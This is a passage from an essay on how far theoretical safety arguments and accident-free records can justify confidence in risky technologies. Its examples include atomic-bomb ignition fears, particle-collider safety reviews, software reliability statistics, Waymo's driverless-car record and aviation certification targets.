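Philosophers use the name Pascal's mugging for a more general worry about taking unrefuted warnings seriously. If a tiny chance of a huge disaster is enough to stop a project, anyone could stop any project by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger launch, argues that this objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is reasonable but limited, because those probabilities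 come from the kind of expert judgement that nobody has been able to check.

### Arguments that rest on theory

Nobody can run a machine a few times to test whether it will destroy the planet, so the case for its safety has to rest largely on a calculation. The chance of an error in that calculation can matter more than the risk it estimates. In the earlier example from Ord and colleagues, a report put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument was flawed raised the total to about one in a million.

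To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. Someone who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, with its position and speed and perhaps the pull of other planets, and the calculation works out the path. If T, M and C mean that the theory and the model are adequate and the calculation is correct, the chance that the argument is sound is

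P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Each part has failed in the past. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Good statistics on such errors are rare. Ord and colleagues found that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. Scientists probably do better and have more time to check, but Ord's group suggests that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations would not be surprising.

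### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the fire might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, looked into it and thought it incredibly unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

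Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first explosions. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided.

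They also acknowledged a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning, as the physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). They called for more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

That work came in the early 1950s, when Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds built an accelerator at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and measured the nitrogen reaction. They found it too rare to make ignition a credible threat, according to a history published by the plant. It was also rarer than Teller's group had assumed, which confirmed that their assumption was cautious. For security reasons, nobody had told the experimenters directly why the figures mattered. This may have made the result more trustworthy, since people who don't know which answer would be reassuring are less likely to lean towards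 it.

Later work on weapons also gave reassurance. In the interview Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that weapon designers had found it very difficult to ignite even liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fuses far more easily than nitrogen. When he watched the first test in 1945, he was completely certain that the air would not burn and worried only that a part he had helped to design might not work.

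Arthur Compton, the official in charge as director of the Chicago laboratory, had much less to go on. He reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had come out above three in a million, and that it had come out slightly lower. Horgan's account of the same interview gives one in three million, a ninth of that. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In Bethe's view, Compton went on worrying because he had never seen the calculations. Like him, people who have to make such decisions usually have the conclusion without the argument for it.

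### The Castle Bravo test

Los Alamos physicists made a much worse prediction in 1954. They expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, and gave a range of 4 to 8 million. The explosion reached 15 million, almost double their maximum, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* describes how fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

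The designers misjudged the fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that only 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, the kind they were relying on. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they had not expected to add much to the explosion. But neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and tritium releases a great deal of energy when it fuses.

Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, since the designers knew the underlying theory but left out a reaction. The predicted range of 4 to 8 million tons covered only the uncertainties they had thought of. Because the bomb was secret, few people could have pointed out the omission, so a lack of objections beforehand would have been weak evidence that the prediction was right.

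Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition report also left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests later doubled the proportion of this carbon in the air. The reaction could not have kept a fire going, so the report's conclusion stood, but nothing in the report could have guaranteed that its omissions would be harmless. Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists with every reason to be careful can miss something large. It doesn't show how often such arguments fail, because Ord and colleagues picked it as an example of failure.

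### Strange matter and the Moon

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

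Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists reviewed for Brookhaven the fear that strange matter made in its collider could cause a disaster. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions that would all have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make one, and the lump would need a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel a positive one. The physicists thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two.

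They also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei strike other iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's lifetime. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

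To apply this to RHIC, the physicists had to assume that iron would behave roughly like gold, and that a fast-moving strangelet made by a cosmic ray could come to rest on the Moon without breaking up. Under their most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of catastrophe was below about 1 in 10,000. In the first version of the review, they said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

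Kent was astonished that anyone could describe such a chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable, and he later suggested how the mistake had come about. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. But if the chance were 1 in 10,000, they would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving anyway. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a large risk but very weak evidence against a small one. In the search formula, d is over 99.99% for a risk of 1 in 1,000, 63% for 1 in 10,000, and under 10% for 1 in 100,000.

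A second group, at CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to put an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk over RHIC's ten years. They concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because at that level of risk a run of 500 million years would be expected to destroy the Earth once. He also multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives an average of 120 deaths. He thought no government would allow a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is the ordinary way to compare a small chance of a large loss with a certain smaller one, though the group's leader called it "absurd".

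The CERN group also had a reason to find the collisions safe, because CERN was planning similar ones and a finding of danger would have hurt it as well. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, which gave CERN's physicists some reason not to clear a rival's machine and might make them look more independent than Brookhaven's group.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrase and refined their calculations, which made the weakest bound 1 in 100,000. They now stressed that they had never considered the cosmic-ray evidence central, and that no bound is possible if critics may make arbitrarily pessimistic assumptions about the physics. For example, a critic could get around the Moon argument by supposing that only gold nuclei make strangelets, but this wouldn't make strangelets at RHIC any more likely.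 This is a good reply, and Kent accepted that the theoretical case might be sufficient and that the real risk might well be zero, since a bound is not an estimate. But he complained that officials and the public had been told something else. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

Another flaw went unnoticed for longer. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. If collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so checking whether the Earth still exists is a search with a d of zero. They corrected the argument with a model of when planets formed and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

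### The LHC's changing safety argument

CERN's first study of the LHC, in 2003, relied on the theory that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, according to *The Black Hole Case*. Most physicists believe this, but nobody has observed it, and one of the theory's leading experts, William Unruh, began to raise doubts. In 2008 CERN published a new review by five people, four of whom worked at CERN.

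Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, still expected black holes to evaporate but put much more weight on cosmic rays. They calculated that cosmic rays at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions had struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. The Earth had therefore already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

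Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that this argument also had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the five reviewers, looked for objects in space dense enough to stop the fast ones. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields may slow the incoming cosmic rays too much. According to *The Black Hole Case*, they relied instead on eight white dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, which had the right mass, age and magnetic field. If stable black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they should already have destroyed those stars.

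*The Black Hole Case* accuses CERN's reviewers of overstating this result by citing the Earth's survival, even though Giddings and Mangano had said the Earth might not stop every such black hole. The complaint is partly fair, but CERN's review explains the problem of fast particles a few pages later and answers it with the dense stars.

The reviewers changed their argument but kept their conclusion, which also matters. People do this when they have decided the answer in advance, but also when a true conclusion has several good arguments for it. An official could try to tell which is the case by asking the reviewers what result would have led them to advise against switching the machine on.

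Ord and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, admire how the work by Giddings and Mangano fits together. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays, which have done no harm. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, the dense stars show that they grow too slowly to matter. If each of these three arguments had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But Kent warns that theoretical and astronomical arguments often share assumptions. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake that ruined all three would be a thousand times as large.

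### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

Ord and colleagues then asked what an official would have to believe to approve the LHC. Suppose the official would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and thought the review should not settle the question.

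*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) is more pessimistic. It suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the LHC's safety assessment contains an error, partly because about a tenth of the statistical results in two leading journals were flawed. This chance makes up most of the paper's upper bound on the risk. The upper bound is correct, but it would be a very poor estimate of the risk, since it assumes that if the assessment contains any error, the LHC will destroy the Earth. The errors in those journals were largely slips in rounding and copying. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found was more serious, but it didn't overturn the conclusion.

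Someone who learns that a safety argument is flawed should go back to how likely they would have thought a disaster was without it. For strangelets that probability is already low, because the disaster requires several unlikely things to be true at once. For a reactor or a virus, which can kill people in a well-understood way, it may be quite high, so the safety argument has to lower it much further. Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the objection that their argument would forbid someone to drop a pencil. Nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil would end the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it.

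The argument against simply accepting a safety report's risk estimate could itself be wrong, as its proponents admit, but this makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an official should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The official should then put the risk at about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

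Searching harder for the flaw is a better response than adjusting the number. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observes that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, and that this habit is dangerous when the idea is a way the world could be destroyed. He wanted one group to build the case for safety and another to argue against it. Ord and colleagues recommend much the same, with the two sides criticising each other's work over several rounds and other people repeating the calculations independently. Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and to start long before the machine was ready. Critics who first see the argument two weeks before the machine is switched on will probably find no flaw, even if there is one.

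## How much safety does a run without accidents prove?

Even a careful argument that a technology is safe may have a flaw that nobody finds, so officials also look at its record so far. A run without accidents is some evidence of safety, because each flight or working day could have exposed a hidden danger. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how long the run has lasted compared with how often an unsafe system would have an accident.

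### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians often ask how high p could be before such a run would have been less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest plausible value is

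p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/n, so 300 trials give a bound of about 1 in 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a safety system that has to work when called on. It would have to respond correctly 4,602 times in a row to show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 calls.

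The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk was then about 1 in 8 per flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe. The safe flights were therefore almost no evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Most systems with a clean record probably have a lower accident rate than their upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. The chance that the true rate is below a 95% bound is also not necessarily 95%, because it depends on how likely the system was to be unsafe in the first place. This is why the likelihood ratio is useful here. If an unsafe system would have an accident once in m trials on average, and a safe one almost never, a clean run of n trials has a likelihood ratio of about e^(n/m) in favor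 of safety. The ratio is about 20 when n is three times m, but only about 1.1 when n is a tenth of m, which would raise an official's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to about 82%.

### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep working. Let λ be its failure rate per hour, so that it has a chance of e^(−λt) of lasting t hours. Someone who knows nothing about the system might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of lasting another t hours over all possible rates gives

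∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 such hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting the billion hours that aviation requires of critical systems.

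That requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

A developer might point instead to its record with earlier products. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1-in-12 chance that the next product will miss its target. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new product is just like the old ones and that the developer knows they all succeeded. The developer probably doesn't know this if success means less than one failure in a billion hours.

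Littlewood and Strigini agree that it is unrealistic to assume an engineer starts out this ignorant, so they also worked out what an engineer would have to believe before a short test to draw a strong conclusion from it. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the engineer in their example would have to give it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test adds only four percentage points.

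Prior belief can have a sound basis. Engineers can trust a new bridge because they understand the physics and have made it stronger than it needs to be, and aviation relies heavily on the records of earlier, similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini think software gives much less basis for prior belief, because it has no margin of strength and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

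Fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests either. When engineers tested one military-style command and control system, they fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later repairs help less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and another long test may be the only way to find out.

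Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They added that using several programs together would not solve the problem, because nobody could confirm by experiment that such reliable programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main conclusion but changed the emphasis. Faster computers allowed far more simulated testing, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testing software would recognise a wrong answer. In a rewrite of their earlier paper, they would say more about how confident anyone can be in a claim, as well as how strong the claim is. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 calls. The limit depends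 on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

Some people had used the 1993 paper to defend aviation's existing practice of approving software because its makers had followed good methods. They argued that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. But Littlewood and Strigini thought it better for regulators to do the calculation and find few grounds for confidence than to avoid it.

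### Working from cautious beliefs

If regulators must rely mostly on prior belief, they need a way to use it without trusting it too much. British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had a software system to shut it down in an emergency. The plan required the software to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup without software. Regulators accepted this less strict figure based on the design process and analysis of the program, and they licensed the reactor before extensive tests supported it.

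In the discussions, some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly sure a system's chance of failure was no higher than 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat it as certain to be no higher than 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is justified. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the beliefs that experts can defend and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

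Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 calls, and can't say anything more precise. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 99% chance that the system fails exactly once in 2,000 calls and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next call is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of this comes from the engineer's 1% of doubt.

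A short test greatly lowers the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails can't pass it. After 50 calls without a failure, that chance is about 1 in 1,700. But further testing can never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the engineer hasn't said how likely any lower chance is. This limit doesn't apply if the engineer sees some chance that the system has no faults at all, since enough successful calls will raise even a small initial chance of perfection towards certainty. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could sensibly believe this of a very simple program, but not of a complex one.

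### Tests that all pass for the same reason

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor isn't quite sure they are. In their model, a failure can make another failure more likely on the next trial, so failures and successes come in runs. At the extreme, a system either fails on every trial or on none. If its chance of failing is 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a million clean trials are no stronger evidence of safety than one.

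Salako and Zhao considered assessors who saw a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster in this way. They calculated the lowest confidence such an assessor could justify in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. As the run without failures grew longer, this confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have with independent trials, but then it peaked and fell towards zero. An assessor who assumed independence would have become almost certain that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

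A longer run of successes can be evidence against safety, as a simplified case shows. An official is 95% confident that a system is good, meaning that it fails about once in 100,000 trials. The official sees a 5% chance that the system is bad and the test is broken, so that the test reports a success every time. After 100,000 clean trials, the official's confidence should have fallen to about 87%, because a good system had only a 37% chance of getting that far. After a million, it should be below 0.1%, because a good system would almost certainly have failed by then.

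The decline happens only because the official has ruled out a perfect system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that someone who thinks the system might be perfect doesn't lose confidence in this way, though suspecting that failures cluster still limits how confident they can become. An assessor who initially sees a 70% chance that a system has no faults and a 5% chance of clustering can't justify more than about 93% confidence in the worst case. In some of the paper's examples, a few scattered failures justify more confidence than none, because they show that the test can detect failures and that the failures don't come in runs.

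These are worst cases, not predictions, and for short tests they hardly differ from the results of the usual calculation. They matter most when a developer relies on an enormous number of tests all from the same simulator. An official would then learn more from checking whether the simulator can detect known faults than from another million successful tests.

### When the future differs from the past

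In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) think engineers should rarely apply this kind of statistics to software. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 12,000 hours.

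The date changed while that program stayed the same. Other changes in a program's surroundings can make its record unreliable in less obvious ways, and it is hard to list everything that a program depends on. Changes to the design are easier to notice. Daniels and Tudor say that the count of operating hours should restart whenever the software changes, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier hours. They also point out that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures that were all fixed.

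Even if the system and its surroundings stay the same, an accident rate too low to show up in a trial can cause many accidents in wider use. If a pilot scheme completes 10,000 trips without an accident, the upper bound on its accident rate is about 3 in 10,000 trips. If the service then grows to 10 million trips a year, a rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 accidents a year. Running more copies does not always make up for a short trial. Daniels and Tudor observe that a million copies running for an hour each could never reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear.

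Accidents also tend to cluster, so a record may contain fewer independent trials than it seems to. If a thousand cars drive through the same mild winter, their record covers only one winter's conditions, and the first severe storm could affect them all.

An accident-free record is even weaker evidence of safety when someone may attack the system deliberately. A combination of inputs that would come up by chance once in a billion uses might never appear in years of ordinary service, but an attacker who discovers it can produce it every time. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden functions that a malicious programmer sets to start only under chosen conditions, so the software works normally until then.

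They conclude that mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is a better basis for trust. Tudor's company sells a tool for producing such proofs, so their preference deserves some caution, although the examples don't depend on it. Littlewood has answered the general objection to statistics by arguing that although a program always fails in the same circumstances, nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, and probability is a reasonable way to express that uncertainty. The leap-year program is a good reason to ask what a test period left out, but the 35,040 hours are still some evidence about ordinary days.

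### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover that distance.

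By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't settle their question. Their figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. With a single fatal crash, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes country roads and freeways, whereas analysts have criticised the Waymo data for covering only urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

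The case is much stronger for injuries, because they are common enough to count. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had about 180 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, and luck can't explain such a large gap.

A biased comparison might explain some of the difference. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An outside study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* reports that over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million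 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports a 100% reduction in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, where it had no such crashes. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance. In Atlanta they would have had only about two, and drivers no better than average would have had a 15% chance of having none.

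The miles also span several years in which Waymo changed its software, so the record is better evidence of how its cars have driven so far than of how any particular version drives.

Waymo's supporters can fairly answer that its safety record has already held up through much change. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) includes a statement that safety "remained robust" as the service expanded to airports and to Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Injury crashes there were by then 86% below the human figure. This is evidence that the cars can cope with new places, at least when those places are also city streets.

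Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company had already paused these rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble recognising construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which the cars had entered closed work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year.

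On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country.

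Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101 and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". Human drivers also sometimes drive into work zones, so the episodes don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people on freeways. But the 82% figure isn't evidence that the cars are safer there, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. City driving also gives the cars little practice at noticing that a freeway is closed.

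The department acted before anyone was injured because it could count wrong turns into work zones, which were more frequent than injuries. There had been a dozen, and three more cars made the same mistake after the company tried to fix the problem, which is strong evidence of one specific weakness. A few months of freeway driving without a serious crash would prove very little, since even human drivers have few serious crashes. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence for their safety was much better.

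### Disasters that nobody would survive to record

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the past looks safer than it was because some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Suppose that half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer some catastrophe over a long period, and that intelligent life survives on all 500 planets that escape it but on only 50 of those that don't. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study history, only 50, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Someone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If nobody ever survived the catastrophe, every planet with historians would have a clean record, however great the danger.

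The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that people can't observe their own extinction, but denies that this biases what they should infer from the past. Suppose a man doesn't know whether a revolver is empty or has a bullet in one of its six chambers. He pulls the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still become more confident that the gun is empty, because he was certain to survive with an empty gun and had only a 16% chance of surviving with a loaded one.

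The two views give different likelihood ratios for a clean history. Suppose the catastrophe strikes either 50% or 1% of planets, and leaves survivors on 10% of those it strikes. On the ordinary calculation, which Thomas defends, a planet has a 50% chance of a clean history if the risk is high and a 99% chance if it is low, so a clean history is about twice as likely if the risk is low. If we count only planets with survivors, those chances become 91% and 99.9%, and the ratio is only about 1.1.

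The disagreement depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the collider argument gave the Earth's survival no weight, which fits the view that they shouldn't. Philosophers have not settled how to reason about events that happened before there were any people. Thomas's side seems stronger for dangers that arose after people existed, as in the revolver case, because those people could have written down the odds beforehand.

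Even if survival counts fully as evidence, a short period of it doesn't prove much. The world has had nuclear weapons for 81 years without a war that ended civilisation. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk of such a war at about 3.7% a year. At that level of risk, the chance of avoiding one for another century would be about 2%.

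## Why is the safety of airliners better known than that of reactors?

Airliners and nuclear reactors have been in commercial service for about equally long, and regulators rely on similar calculations to approve both. By the end of 2025, large jets other than Soviet, Russian and Chinese models had made 998 million flights, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Power reactors had run for a combined total of only about 20,000 years. So anyone can check much of what engineers predicted about airliners, but most of their predictions about reactors are still untested.

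### The one-in-a-billion target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures by what they would do to an aircraft. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins and should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) adds that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe.

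The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure came from a fairly rough calculation. In the 1970s, airliners had about four accidents per million hours, and safety officials blamed roughly a tenth of these on aircraft systems, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. The officials set a stricter target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which allowed each less than one per billion hours. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, describes the figure of a hundred as an arbitrary assumption.

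Since nobody can test a part for a billion hours, engineers rely on backups. If a component fails on one flight in 10,000, and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both should fail on one flight in 100 million. But if one in a hundred of the component's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, both will fail on about one flight in a million, and a third copy with the same weakness would hardly help.

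Such common-cause failures can be hard to foresee. McCormick and colleagues describe an airliner whose designers had placed its four generator control units close together in the belly. A galley sink above them overflowed and ruined all four.

The tests also involve judgement. Engineers test whether an engine can survive bird strikes by running it at full power and firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. According to Downer, experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

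Software doesn't wear out, and testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible. Developers of airliner software therefore follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and show that the tests have exercised the code. The worse a failure would be, the more rigour the standard requires. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure in software certified under this standard.

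That record is impressive, but DO-178C covers only whether software does what its requirements specify. Engineers have to decide separately whether those requirements are safe. Following the standard also doesn't establish how often the software will fail. Littlewood and Strigini think good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, but not that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

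### The aviation paradox

Downer argues that calculations like these should not be reliable. To predict one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need tests and models that match the real world almost perfectly, and every test leaves something out. Yet airliners in service turn out to be about as reliable as the engineers calculated. He calls this the aviation paradox.

The accident figures mostly support him. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) covers 136 jets that were destroyed or damaged beyond repair between 1994 and 2003 in accidents whose cause investigators had established. The investigators named the aircraft itself as the primary cause of 19 of these losses. Airlines made about 169 million flights in those years, averaging about two hours each, so the aircraft was the primary cause of roughly one loss per 18 million flight hours. This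 rate is lower than the target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together.

The same figures cannot confirm the one-in-a-billion target for any particular failure. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three billion flight hours without that failure, and these jets have flown fewer than two billion in total. The comparison also depends on how investigators divide the blame between aircraft and crew.

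### Three supports

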